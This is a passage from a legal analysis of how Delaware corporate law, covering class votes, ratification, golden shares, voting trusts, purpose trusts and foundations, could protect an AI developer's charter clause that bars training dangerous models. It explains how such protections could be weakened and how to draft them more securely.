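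The trial judge, J. Travis Laster, who later decided the N-able case, found much of this persuasive. Lebovitch and Meyer quote him calling the companies' interpretation "incoherent" and the power to sue "foundational", because stockholders who cannot go to court cannot enforce their other rights. He also doubted that more class votes would cause much trouble, since the votes "should be easy to get" if an amendment was good for all stockholders. But he thought he had to follow the 1942 and 1993 decisions, and ruled for the companies.

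The Supreme Court affirmed. Seitz read section 242(b)(2) together with section 151(a), which lets a company create classes with different rights, and section 102(a)(4), which requires the charter to set those rights out. The three sections use nearly the same words in the same order. A class vote therefore protects only the powers, preferences and special rights that section 151(a) authorizes for a class and that the charter sets out. Owners of any class of stock can sue a careless officer, so that ability was not a power specific to the Class A stock.

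Seitz also answered the point about drafting accidents. Section 394 makes the DGCL part of every charter, so the default of one vote per share counts as expressed in the charter even if nobody wrote it in. This removes the odd result in the voting example but doesn't help with the power to sue, which the court regarded as incidental to owning stock.

The Class A holders wanted to confine the 1942 decision to its facts. Seitz replied that its reasoning had stood for three quarters of a century and that nobody had asked the court to overrule it. Fox and Snap also offered some evidence of what companies had assumed. They named nine companies with several classes of stock that had similarly shielded their directors soon after the law first allowed it in 1986, and eight had not sought a separate class vote. Lebovitch and Meyer objected that one of the eight had acted under New York law. The court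 did not base its decision on this history.

The Class A holders arguably had the better reading of the word "powers" taken alone. But a ruling for them would have cast doubt on decades of amendments that companies had adopted without class votes, and Delaware's courts highly value predictability. A company that writes a stop clause should assume that the narrow reading will last.

### Applying the test to a stop clause

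The specimen stop clause restricts the company and gives no class of stock a right to exercise. Suppose investors hold a company's voting Class A stock and employees hold its nonvoting Class B stock. Some of the employees joined because of the stop clause. Now suppose the board and the investors want to delete it. The employees would lose something they value, but their shares would still carry the same claims on dividends and assets, so Class B gets no vote on the deletion.

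The employees could point out that the stop clause, unlike the power to sue officers, is written in the charter. That would meet only half of the test in Fox and Snap, because the charter must also make the right a feature of the class's own shares. They might add that stockholders can sue a company that violates its charter, and that deleting the clause leaves them nothing to enforce. But stockholders of every class can do that, which is why the Class A holders lost. Even the broader reading of "powers" might not have helped the employees, because the Fox and Snap amendments removed only a remedy for breaches of the officers' duty, while deleting a stop clause removes the duty itself and leaves the power to sue unchanged.

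The result is different if the charter gives one class the right to approve changes to the clause. For example, the terms of an invented Class M might provide that the company may not amend or repeal the stop clause without the approval of a majority of the Class M shares. Section 151(a) lets a class have special voting powers, the charter states this one, and no other class has it. The company cannot avoid the vote by first deleting the approval requirement, because that would adversely change a special right of Class M, and section 242(b)(2) gives the class a vote on such a change. The stop clause can have the same wording in both examples, but it is protected only in the second, because a class of stock has a right over it.

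A company can give this right to a single class to avoid uncertainty over whether shared rights trigger a class vote. In *Orban*, Allen described the rights that trigger one as "not shared with other classes", so a company might be able to remove a right that every class holds without separate votes. Seitz seems to have been less strict, since one vote per share can count as a class power even though many classes have it.

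The right should also require the class's approval rather than merely let the class object. In *Aldridge v. Franco Wyoming Oil Co* (Layton 1940), the court refused to protect a class's power to block any candidate for director by casting 40% of its votes against them, because the statute "as it is now written" did not authorize a bare veto over elections. The decision is old and concerned director elections rather than charter changes, but the safer wording has no drawback. The charter must also extend the right to mergers, since common and preferred stock ordinarily vote on a merger as a single class under Delaware law, as Lamb noted in a 2005 Court of Chancery case.

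### Classes and series

Section 242(b)(2) has a separate rule for series, the subdivisions of a class. If an amendment adversely changes the rights of one series but not those of the whole class, only that series votes. If it affects the whole class, the class votes together and no series can block the amendment unless it has enough shares. Only classes, not series, vote separately on changes to authorized shares and par value.

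Whether an approval right belongs to one series or to the whole class matters when new investors keep buying stock of that class. Suppose a foundation buys all 10 million shares of Series A preferred stock in an AI developer's first financing round, and later investors buy 90 million preferred shares in other series. If only Series A has the right to approve changes to the stop clause, the foundation controls the vote. If the preferred stock votes as a single class, removing the clause takes 50,000,001 of the 100 million shares, and the later investors can supply all of them.

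Companies can also be wrong about whether their stock consists of classes or series. *Garfield v. Boxed, Inc.*, which the Court of Chancery decided in December 2022, concerned a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market to merge with a private business. The SPAC had Class A and Class B common stock and proposed to authorize more Class A shares for its merger. According to Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Provides Remedy to Multi-Share Class Corporations Uncertainty After Boxed* (2023), most corporate lawyers regarded Class A and Class B common stock as two series of one class, which would mean that the Class A holders did not need to vote separately.

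The court held that the two kinds of common stock were separate classes. The charter called them "Class A" and "Class B" and, as Troutman Pepper (2023) explained, allowed the board to issue preferred stock in series but had no similar provision for common stock. The Class A holders were therefore entitled to separate votes on the new shares and on a proposal to opt out of such votes in future.

A company that gives certain stock a right over its stop clause should state whether that stock is a class or a series and use the same word throughout the charter. Calling a series "Class M" in one article and "Series M" in another would risk the kind of dispute the SPAC had.

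### When a company misses a required class vote

If a company amends its charter without a required class vote, the amendment can be challenged, and so can any stock whose issuance depended on it. After the Boxed decision, many companies that had merged with SPACs were unsure whether their shares were valid. Laster referred to a "SPAC apocalypse" in the Fox and Snap ruling. A company can repair such a mistake by ratifying the act under section 204 of the DGCL or by asking the Court of Chancery to validate it under section 205.

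Delaware Code's *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock* (2024) requires a board ratifying a defective act to adopt a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what went wrong. If the act needed a stockholder vote, ratifying it needs one too. The company must give at least 20 days' notice of the meeting to all its stockholders, including those with nonvoting stock, and to those who held stock when the act took place. Holders cannot vote shares of doubtful validity. The company may also have to file a certificate of validation with the state. Ratification makes the act valid from its original date, and anyone who wants to challenge the ratification generally has 120 days to do so.

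A company cannot use ratification to avoid a class vote, because ratification requires any class vote that the DGCL or the charter required at the time of the original act. If a company deleted its stop clause without Class M's approval, it would have to ask Class M to ratify the deletion.

However, Section 204 does not require the approval of a class that no longer has any shares outstanding. A company could delete a stop clause without Class M's approval, buy back or redeem all the Class M stock, and then ratify the deletion with the votes of the remaining stockholders. The holder can guard against this by refusing to sell the stock and making sure the charter does not let the company redeem it.

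Section 205 is less predictable because it gives the court broad discretion. The Delaware Code allows the company, any director or any stockholder to apply. The company can do so without an opponent in court, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware Corporation Law*. The court considers who would be harmed if it validated the act or refused to, along with anything else it thinks fair. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* explains that the court can also change or waive the ratification procedure. The company must actually have taken some action, however defective, according to a case summary on JD Supra. The court therefore cannot validate a repeal that the company only meant to adopt.

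Morgan Lewis reported that dozens of companies applied under section 205 within about two months of the Boxed decision. Gunderson Dettmer's *Delaware Ruling Retroactively Validates De-SPAC Stockholder Votes Approving Share Increase Charter Amendments* describes a ruling in which the court validated both the earlier votes and the shares that companies had issued based on those votes.

The SPACs were sympathetic applicants because they had made a mistake that most corporate lawyers would have made, and without the court's help, innocent investors might have found that their shares were invalid. A board that knowingly ignored Class M would have a much weaker case, but that case could grow stronger with time. If the company sold billions of dollars of stock after deleting the stop clause, undoing the deletion could hurt the new investors, and the court could weigh their losses against those of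 Class M's holder. The holder would therefore do best to sue within days, before the company closes its next financing round.

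## Creating a class of stock that can veto removal

Courts protect only the rights that a charter gives to a particular class of stock, so a company that wants a class vote on its stop clause has to write that vote into the charter. It can create a class solely to hold this veto. The holder usually has no claim on the company's profits, but the company needs the holder's consent to change the clause. A term that forbids listed actions without a class's consent is called a protective provision. Venture investors routinely negotiate these provisions to protect their money.

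Governments have used the same device, called a "golden share". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), they usually keep one when they privatize a company in a strategic industry, and the United Kingdom has one in the defense company BAE Systems. Some businesses with a social mission have adapted the idea. Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes an American model in which a Delaware PBC gives its managers all the votes, its investors all the economic rights and an independent foundation a set of vetoes.

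### Votes without economic value

Under section 151(a) of the DGCL, a charter can set a class of stock's voting rights and economic rights independently. A company could therefore authorize a single share of the hypothetical Class M in its charter, sell it for $1, pay no dividends on it and let it vote only on changes to the stop clause.

The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a class's voting powers to depend on outside events, as a stop clause can. Class M might have no vote on directors until the Independent Evaluator finds that the company has broken the stop clause, and then gain the right to elect a majority of the board.

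If the charter allows it, the board can create a new series of stock by resolution, without a stockholder vote. This is quick, but the resulting veto stock is weaker. Unless the resolution provides otherwise, the board can later increase the number of shares in the series, up to the total authorized for its class. It could issue two more shares of a one-share series to friendly investors, who would then outvote the original holder. If nobody holds any shares of the series, the board can remove it from the charter by itself. It is safer to put veto stock in the charter from the start and fix the number of shares there.

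### The tie-breaking share at Giant Food

Delaware allows stock with a vote and almost no economic value. This was once in doubt, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such a share in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), a dispute between the two families that controlled the supermarket company Giant Food.

N. M. Cohen and Samuel Lehrman founded the company in 1935, and their families owned equal amounts of its voting stock. The Cohens' Class AC stock elected two directors and the Lehrmans' Class AL stock elected the other two. Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, and his children quarreled over some of his shares. A settlement allowed his son Jacob to acquire all the Class AL stock, but the Cohens insisted on adding a fifth director to prevent deadlock.

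The company amended its charter on 31 December 1949 to create Class AD, a class of one share with a par value of $10. The holder could elect the fifth director but would receive no dividends and would get no more than $10 if the company closed down. The company could redeem the share for $10 if four of the five directors agreed. Both families and the whole board approved the plan, and the board issued the share to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer.

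Danzansky elected himself and served for fourteen years without having to break a tie. Then, on 1 October 1964, he and the Cohens voted their stock for a resolution giving him a fifteen-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares. The board made him president the same day by three votes to two, with both Lehrman directors opposed. In December he left the board and used the share to elect an investment banker in his place. Jacob Lehrman sued the same day, arguing that the share had been illegal from the beginning.

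Lehrman mainly argued that the share amounted to a voting trust, an arrangement in which stockholders transfer shares to a trustee who votes them. Delaware then limited voting trusts to ten years, and this arrangement had lasted longer. He said each family had in effect given Danzansky part of its voting power, leaving each with 40% and Danzansky with the decisive 20%. The court disagreed because both families still voted all their own shares as they wished. Creating the new share had diluted their power, as any new voting stock does, but had not separated their votes from their stock. It made no legal difference that the class had only one share or that the share cost $10.

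Lehrman also argued that public policy forbade stock that had votes but no real stake in the company. The court answered that section 151(a) expressly allows stock with economic rights and no votes, and also allows the reverse. If this left a loophole in the law on voting trusts, the legislature could close it.

Finally, he objected that the directors had unlawfully delegated their duties to a tie-breaker. Directors generally cannot give away their duty to manage the company, but section 141(a) lets the charter provide otherwise, and the stockholders had made this arrangement through the charter. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Abercrombie v. Davies*, in which a private agreement required eight directors to submit a disputed question to an arbitrator if seven of them could not agree. That agreement was not in the charter, so section 141(a) did not authorize it.

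The reasoning about section 151(a) applies easily to Class M, since a vote limited to changes in one clause is a narrower power than electing a director who votes on everything. However, every Giant Food stockholder had approved the share, which the court mentioned. Unanimity is probably unnecessary, because an ordinary majority can validly amend a charter. Still, a stockholder who had voted against a veto class would have a somewhat better argument than Lehrman did.

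The Delaware Supreme Court did not rule on Lehrman's separate claim that Danzansky's appointment breached the families' agreement. Still, the facts show that the holder of a share with no economic value can use it for personal gain, so it matters a great deal who holds it.

### A veto or a right to elect directors

The Giant Food share elected a director, while Class M would have a veto over listed actions. Anthropic's Class T stock mainly follows the Giant Food design.

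The holder of a veto can keep the stop clause in the charter by refusing consent, even if every director and every other stockholder wants to delete it. A stockholder who does not control the company generally need not give reasons for its vote. But a veto offers little protection if the company leaves the clause in place and violates it. The holder would have to discover the violation, which might be hard from outside the company, and then ask a court to order the company to stop.

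If the holder of a class of stock can elect a majority of the board, the directors it elects can refuse to propose an amendment to the safety clause and can order employees to stop a training run. Under section 141(k) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, only that class can vote to remove those directors without cause, so investors who hold other classes could not simply replace them.

Directors, however, owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, not to the class that elected them. They have to follow the stop clause while it is in force, but they may conclude in good faith that the company should propose deleting it, especially if the company is running out of money and a new investor will invest only if the clause is removed. A right to elect directors therefore protects the clause only as long as those directors think the company should keep it.

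For a stop clause, the veto seems the more important of the two. The right to elect one director would be a useful addition. That director could not block anything alone but would see board papers and could learn of a breach early.

### Drafting the veto

An invented set of terms for Class M could begin with the stop clause itself:

> Without the prior written consent of the holder of the Class M share, the Corporation shall not amend, repeal or waive the Stop Clause or any definition it uses, or allow a subsidiary to do anything the Stop Clause forbids the Corporation to do.

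The word "prior" prevents the company from training the model and asking for consent after it has spent the money. Without the reference to subsidiaries, a company could set up a subsidiary with an ordinary charter and train the model there, because the specimen stop clause binds only "the Corporation".

The next term deals with indirect ways of removing the clause:

> Without the same consent, the Corporation shall not adopt any provision inconsistent with the Stop Clause, transfer a Covered Model or the means of training one to anyone not bound by an equivalent clause, or achieve any such result by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise.

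This wording addresses the Trade Desk and UPS cases, in which a conversion and a merger overrode a protected charter term. It also covers the sale of models and computers to a new company, which the specimen supermajority rule did not. A real charter would need to define "the means of training one" so that the company could still replace old computers without asking permission.

The veto stock needs protection too:

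> The Corporation shall have one authorized share of Class M stock. Without the holder's prior written consent, the Corporation shall not increase that number, change any right of Class M or give any other stock a right to override Class M.

Some of this repeats section 242(b)(2), which already gives a class a vote on changes that adversely affect its special rights. But a company could claim that a change was neutral or even helpful, and requiring consent for every change avoids that dispute. The limit of one share prevents the board from selling more Class M stock to people who would vote the other way.

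Another term stops the company from getting rid of the share:

> The Corporation shall not redeem the Class M share, convert it into other stock, or cancel or exchange it in a merger or other transaction, without the holder's prior written consent.

Section 151 lets a charter make stock redeemable or convertible, either at the company's option or when a specified event occurs. The Giant Food share was redeemable at the company's option. Even without a redemption term, a merger can turn a share into a right to receive cash, so the veto has to cover mergers that would leave the stop clause intact but eliminate Class M.

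The last term covers a holder who does not answer or no longer exists:

> The Class M holder's silence does not count as consent. If nobody can exercise the rights of Class M, the Appointing Body shall name a new holder within 90 days. Until someone can exercise those rights, the Corporation may take an action that requires the holder's consent only if holders of at least 90% of the voting power of all outstanding stock approve it.

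A charter might instead treat silence as consent after, say, thirty days. That would keep an inattentive holder from stalling an amendment, but it would also let the company send a request when it knew the holder could not respond in time. Treating silence as refusal is safer for a stop clause, because deleting the clause late is usually less harmful than deleting it by accident.

A vacancy is harder to deal with. If a foundation holding the share dissolves without a successor, there may be no one who can give or refuse consent. A charter could forbid any change until a new holder takes over, but in a long vacancy this would start to resemble the unamendable clause that a court would probably strike down. The 90% vote leaves a way to fix a broken definition in the meantime, but it also gives investors who can reach 90% a reason to prolong the vacancy. The Appointing Body should therefore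 be independent of the company.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The charter of U.S. Steel, a steelmaker incorporated in Delaware, has a recent example of a broad veto. Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy the company in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025 after the companies accepted a national security agreement. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the agreement gave the federal government a "noneconomic" golden share, which lets it appoint one independent director and veto certain business decisions.

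Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a critical article about the deal, reproduces the veto from a version of the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. Without written consent, the company may not:

- amend, repeal or waive any provision of its charter, except as the national security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States;
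- reduce, waive or delay the capital investments listed in the charter;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, apart from temporary idling and events beyond its control;
- disregard the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
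- let its average spot prices over any six months fall below 85% of a published index;
- accept direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- materially change where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers.

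The opening words of the veto are a good model for a stop clause. They forbid the company to take any of the listed actions without consent, "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", and make any such action void. The first item on the list covers waiver as well as amendment, and it protects the whole charter, including the veto.

This version required the consent of Donald Trump by name while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. It did not tie the veto to stock ownership. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote in November 2025 that he held the company's Class G preferred stock and that the consent rights were in a different article of the charter. A person merely named in a charter relies on its wording, but if the veto is attached to a class of stock, the holder also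 has a statutory vote on adverse changes to the class's special rights.

The government used the veto within months. U.S. Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close the Granite City steelworks in Illinois. Paoli (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* that the administration refused to allow the closure. According to *Tools of Statecraft*, the company was still complying when the comment appeared in 2026.

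This is encouraging evidence that a company will obey a veto that costs it money, but the holder of this veto is unusual. The federal government can put pressure on a steelmaker through tariffs, contracts and investigations, while a private foundation could do little except sue. *Tools of Statecraft* attributes the golden share's legal security mainly to the wide powers Congress gave the executive branch over foreign acquisitions, whereas the holder of Class M would have to rely on section 151(a) and the Giant Food decision.

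### Why a contract is not enough

A company could instead contract with a foundation not to change the stop clause without the foundation's consent. This would avoid a charter amendment, but the law on such contracts has been unstable.

The investment bank Moelis & Company made an agreement of this kind with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, when it went public in 2014. Croke Fairchild's *Implications of decision in West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis* (2024) lists issuing stock and taking on large debts among the actions that needed his approval. A pension fund that owned stock challenged the agreement. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held many of the agreement's terms invalid under section 141(a). The agreement limited the board's power but was not part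 of the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court had drawn essentially the same distinction between limits inside and outside the charter in the Giant Food case.

Investors had used similar agreements for years, and the legislature responded quickly with section 122(18) of the DGCL, which took effect on 1 August 2024 (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*). The section lets a corporation contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its actions or to require someone's approval before it acts. The corporation must receive something in return, and the contract cannot override the charter or include a term that would be unlawful in a charter. Rock and Kahan (2026), in *The New Political Economy*, describe this and other recent changes to the DGCL as unprecedented and "far from technical".

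The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late, about nine years after the agreement. Mondaq reports that the fund's claims arose in 2014 and that the court applied a three-year limit by analogy. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid or how section 122(18) should apply.

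A contractual veto over the stop clause is therefore probably lawful now, but it would be weaker than one in the charter. The company and the foundation could cancel the contract without a stockholder vote. If the company broke the contract, the foundation might have trouble proving a financial loss, since it has no economic stake, and would need to persuade a court to order the company to honor it. If the charter requires a class vote, an amendment passed without one is itself open to challenge, whereas a breach of contract would not necessarily undo the amendment. A contract may work best as a supplement to the charter, for example by requiring the company to send the foundation its safety evaluations.

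The 2026 ruling in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* also matters to anyone who holds a veto in a charter. The pension fund argued that the agreement was void, which would have ruled out delay as a defense. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to do what it did, not whether the method it chose was lawful. It found the terms at most voidable, so the fund's delay barred its claim.

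A company that deleted a stop clause without Class M's consent could try the same argument, since it could lawfully have deleted the clause with consent. The U.S. Steel wording makes such acts void from the start, which might help the holder resist the argument, but the holder would be unwise to rely on that wording and wait three years to sue.

### Signs of a weak veto class

Some veto classes give their holder little power, even if they look strong in a summary of the charter. A right to be notified or consulted, for instance, lets the holder object to the removal of a stop clause but not prevent it. A consent right that the holder may not "unreasonably" withhold is better, but the company could sue over each refusal, and a judge would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to worry about a particular AI model.

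An expiry date can be just as damaging. U.S. Steel's specific protection for Granite City ends in June 2027, so the company may only have to wait. A veto over removing a stop clause might expire after ten years or when the company first sells shares to the public, possibly before it has built a model dangerous enough for the clause to apply.

The most easily missed weakness is a veto that covers amendment but not waiver. Charters of venture-backed companies commonly let a stated majority of the preferred stock waive the rights of all preferred holders. Suppose a company creates its veto stock as a series of preferred stock with the right to approve any amendment of the stop clause. If the general waiver term applies to that series, later investors who hold the stated majority could waive the veto without amending the charter, and the company could then delete the clause.

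The same charters often convert all preferred stock into common stock when the company goes public or when a majority of the preferred holders ask for it. Veto stock that counts as preferred could then become an ordinary common share with one vote among millions. A company can avoid both problems by making Class M a separate class of common stock, or by exempting it from the general terms on waiver and conversion.

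## Choosing who holds the veto stock: voting trusts, purpose trusts and foundations

A veto over changes to the stop clause is useful only if its holder is willing to use it. A founder could own the Class M share personally, but founders change their minds, sell their shares and die, and an institution can last longer. The main candidates are a voting trust, a purpose trust and a nonprofit foundation. They differ most in whom they must serve and who can make them change their position.

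### Setting up a voting trust

Section 218 of the Delaware Code sets out how stockholders transfer shares to a voting trustee. Suppose a company has issued its Class M share to a founder who wants a trustee to vote it.

The founder and the trustee first sign a written agreement that sets the trust's duration and the terms on which the trustee votes. The agreement may also contain any other lawful provisions consistent with the trust's purpose. The founder then delivers a copy to the company's registered office in Delaware or its principal place of business, where any stockholder or trust beneficiary can inspect it during business hours. Finally, the company cancels the founder's share and issues a new one to the trustee. The new certificate and the company's stock ledger must state that the trustee holds the share under the agreement.

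If several trustees serve under an agreement with no voting rule, the majority decides. If they are evenly divided, the statute splits the vote equally between the two sides, so a tie over a single Class M share would probably produce no consent and leave the stop clause in place.

The ten-year limit at issue in the Giant Food case no longer applies, and a voting trust can now last for "any period of time" the agreement sets. Under the old rule, stockholders could extend a trust for up to ten more years, but only during its last two years. A trust that an AI developer set up in 2021 would have needed an extension by 2031 under that rule, perhaps just as the stop clause began to matter.

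### How courts recognize a voting trust

Stockholders can create a voting trust without meaning to, and the arrangement may be void if they skipped the statutory steps. This happened to six stockholders of the American Independent Oil Company, who together held about 54% of its stock. In 1950 they gave eight agents the exclusive right to vote their shares for ten years and required them to vote the shares as a block. The stockholders said they wanted to keep the largest holder, Phillips Petroleum, from gaining control.

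The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1957) that the agreement was a voting trust, even though it called the trustees "agents". The stockholders had separated the votes from the ownership of their shares, transferred those votes irrevocably for a fixed period, and pooled them to control the company. But they had not transferred the shares on the company's books or filed a copy of the agreement. The court described the result as a secret voting trust, which the statute forbids because other stockholders are entitled to know who controls the company.

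The court took a more flexible approach in *Oceanic Exploration Co. v. Grynberg* (1981). Jack Grynberg and his family owned 76% of Oceanic, an oil company in deep financial trouble. In February 1976 they put 51% of the stock into a four-year voting trust. In June they agreed to put in all their shares, extended the trust to 1981, and gave Oceanic an option to buy the shares at half their market price. They sued a few months later to get out of the deal.

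The family's lawyers argued that the June agreement broke the rules on voting trusts. It extended the trust long before the last two years of its term, and creditors held most of the shares as security, so the family could not deposit them. The Court of Chancery agreed and held the agreement invalid.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision, although both documents had "voting trust" in their titles. It asked whether the arrangement was close enough in substance and purpose to what the statute was meant to regulate. The voting arrangement was one part of a wider rescue of the company, and Oceanic had described the deal openly to its stockholders. The statute's main purpose was to prevent secret combinations of stockholders, so it might not apply to this agreement. The court sent the case back for a trial on the facts.

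A trust that holds only a veto over one clause might also fall outside section 218, because it does not control the company. The company can also stay outside the section by issuing the share directly to its permanent holder, since no stockholder then gives up votes while keeping ownership. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning about the Giant Food share. Still, anyone who sets up a trust with existing shares would be wise to follow the section 218 procedure. The burden is small, and the Oceanic case shows that people who regret a trust will look for technical defects in it.

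### Whether the depositing stockholders can end the trust

A voting trust's central weakness is that it exists for the benefit of the stockholders who deposited their shares. In *H. M. Byllesby & Co. v. Doriot* (1940), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether a sole depositor could end a trust early. Byllesby, an investment bank, owned 75% of one class of common stock in an electric utility holding company. It risked being regulated as a holding company too under a new federal law, so in 1936 it put the shares into a voting trust due to last until 1946. In January 1940 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided the trust did not solve the problem. Byllesby asked the trustees to dissolve the trust or resign in favor of a buyer's nominees, and they refused.

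Byllesby had transferred its shares "irrevocably" under the agreement. The court held that someone who alone created a trust and is its only beneficiary can end it despite that word. The trustees argued that the utility company was also a beneficiary, since the agreement referred to its best interests. The court replied that a company does not become a beneficiary just because it might gain from good voting. The trustees also claimed an interest themselves, citing their pay and the prestige of helping to run a "public utility empire". The court rejected this too and let Byllesby end the trust.

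If one founder alone deposited the Class M share, that founder could therefore probably take it back and consent to deleting the stop clause. Taking shares back would be harder if several founders had deposited them together, because the court regarded irrevocability as a normal feature of a trust that unites several stockholders' votes. But under general trust law everyone with an interest in a trust can agree to end it, so this would protect the clause only until all the founders agreed to do so.

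There may be an exception if other people have relied on a promise that the trust would continue. In *Grynberg v. Burke*, which the Supreme Court later reversed on other grounds, the Court of Chancery refused to hold as a matter of law that the Grynbergs could revoke their trust. Oceanic said it had paid off more than $9 million of debt in reliance on the trust. An employee or customer of an AI developer could try a similar argument, but would have to prove the promise and the reliance. Byllesby's trustees failed to do this with prospectuses that merely described the trust and its expiry date.

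The same problem affects the trustee's duties. A voting trustee answers to the depositors, and the statute makes the trustee responsible only for "individual malfeasance". The agreement can instruct the trustee to refuse consent to any weakening of the stop clause, but the people entitled to enforce that instruction are the most likely to want it changed. A voting trust is therefore useful for holding several founders to a common position, but a poor way to bind them all against a decision they later make together.

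### Purpose trusts

A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries, so no depositor can take the share back unless the agreement reserves that right. Ordinary private trusts must benefit people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Delaware General Assembly first made an exception for noncharitable purposes in the section that also let people leave money for the care of their animals. Section 3556 of Delaware's trust law, as published by Counsel Stack, now validates a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment".

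Such a trust is usually a common-law trust, formed when its creator signs a trust agreement and transfers property to the trustees. It requires no state filing, unlike a Delaware statutory trust, which is created by a public filing. The trust could hold the Class M share, and its purpose could be to keep the stop clause in the charter and see that the company obeys it.

Since there are no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, the agreement can name an enforcer, who may take the trustees to court if they neglect the purpose. If it names nobody, or the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. People can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer if they have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". Everyone has an interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe, so a worried member of the public would probably not qualify.

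The choice of enforcer is nearly as important as the choice of trustees, especially because the trust agreement may give one person the exclusive right to sue. If that person is the company, nobody else can sue trustees who agree to delete the clause at the company's request. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust that the company and groups of its stockholders can enforce, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. For a trust whose only job is to protect a stop clause, an enforcer with no financial stake in the company would be better.

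The law also leaves most other matters to the agreement, so two Delaware purpose trusts can have very little in common. Under a section that the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) amended, the terms of a trust may "expand, restrict, eliminate, or otherwise vary" the general law on trustees. For example, section 3556 makes the enforcer a fiduciary, who must act loyally and carefully for the trust, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

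The trust's purpose needs the most careful wording. If the trustees must "preserve the Stop Clause", their duty is clear and an enforcer could easily prove a violation. If they must help the company balance profit and public benefit, they have nearly as much discretion as the directors of a PBC, and could decide in good faith that humanity would be better off without the clause. However, a very narrow purpose can become obsolete, for example if Congress bans the models that the clause covers. The doctrine of *cy pres* lets a court adapt a trust whose purpose has become impossible, and Delaware's section on it covers noncharitable purpose trusts, judging by its title on LegalFix.

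### Nonprofit foundations

A foundation is a nonprofit, usually a corporation, with a charitable mission that its directors must serve. No private person owns it. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue directors who misuse charitable property. A purpose trust may lack an enforcer like this, with legal powers, a budget and independence from the company.

But an attorney general has thousands of charities to watch and may also care about keeping a large employer in the state. It would be hard to prove that directors betrayed a broad mission, such as making AI benefit humanity, by agreeing to change one clause. If the foundation owns a large stake in the AI developer, as the OpenAI Foundation does in OpenAI, it may also have a financial reason to agree, because deleting the clause could make the stake more valuable and fund more charitable work. A foundation that held only the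 Class M share would not have this incentive.

Foundations may also face a tax problem. According to Carleton University, the United States has since 1969 imposed a stiff tax on those that own more than 20% of a for-profit company, although a 2018 law made an exception under specific conditions. Holding a single share with a narrow veto is unlikely to cause difficulty, but a foundation that also wanted the right to elect most of the board would need tax advice.

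### Comparing the holders

| | Voting trust | Purpose trust | Nonprofit foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Any period, but the depositors may be able to end it early | Can be perpetual | Perpetual unless dissolved |
| Duties owed to | Depositing stockholders | The stated purpose | The charitable mission |
| Main enforcer | Depositing stockholders | A named or court-appointed enforcer | The attorney general |
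| Replacement of trustees or directors | As the agreement provides | As the agreement provides | Usually chosen by the sitting directors |
| Pay | Agreement or separate contract | Agreement or separate contract | Must be reasonable, and appears in public tax filings |
| Disclosure | Stockholders can inspect the agreement | None required by section 3556 | Charter and annual tax filings are public |
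| Money for legal disputes | Whatever the depositors or the company provide | Whatever the creator or the company provides | Its own assets |
| Amending its own terms | Written agreement, with a copy to the company | As the agreement provides | A majority of the board, unless its charter requires more |

A purpose trust is probably the best holder for a narrow veto if its agreement is well drafted. A foundation is better if the founders cannot find a reliable enforcer or want the agreement's main terms to be public. A company could also have a purpose trust hold the share and a foundation act as the trust's enforcer.

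The Class M share produces no income, so a trust that owns nothing else could not afford a lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the company has promised to pay the trust's legal bills, it could delay payment during the dispute. The founders can avoid this by giving the trust several million dollars in cash at the start. They should not give it company stock, because the stock's price might rise if the trustees agreed to delete the clause. For the same reason, the trustees should be paid in cash rather than stock.

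New trustees can change how a trust behaves even if its terms stay the same. If the company appoints them, it can wait for a term to end and pick someone more accommodating. If the sitting trustees choose their successors, the company has less influence, but a small group of friends might run the trust indefinitely. *Set It in Stone* (Lu 2024), a study of companies owned by trusts and foundations, describes another approach used by Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor. Its trust has an oversight committee with members from five groups: farmers, employees, customers, investors, and allies such as nonprofit organizations. Lu recommended limiting the number of trustees with a financial interest. At an AI developer, that limit would apply to most employees as well as investors.

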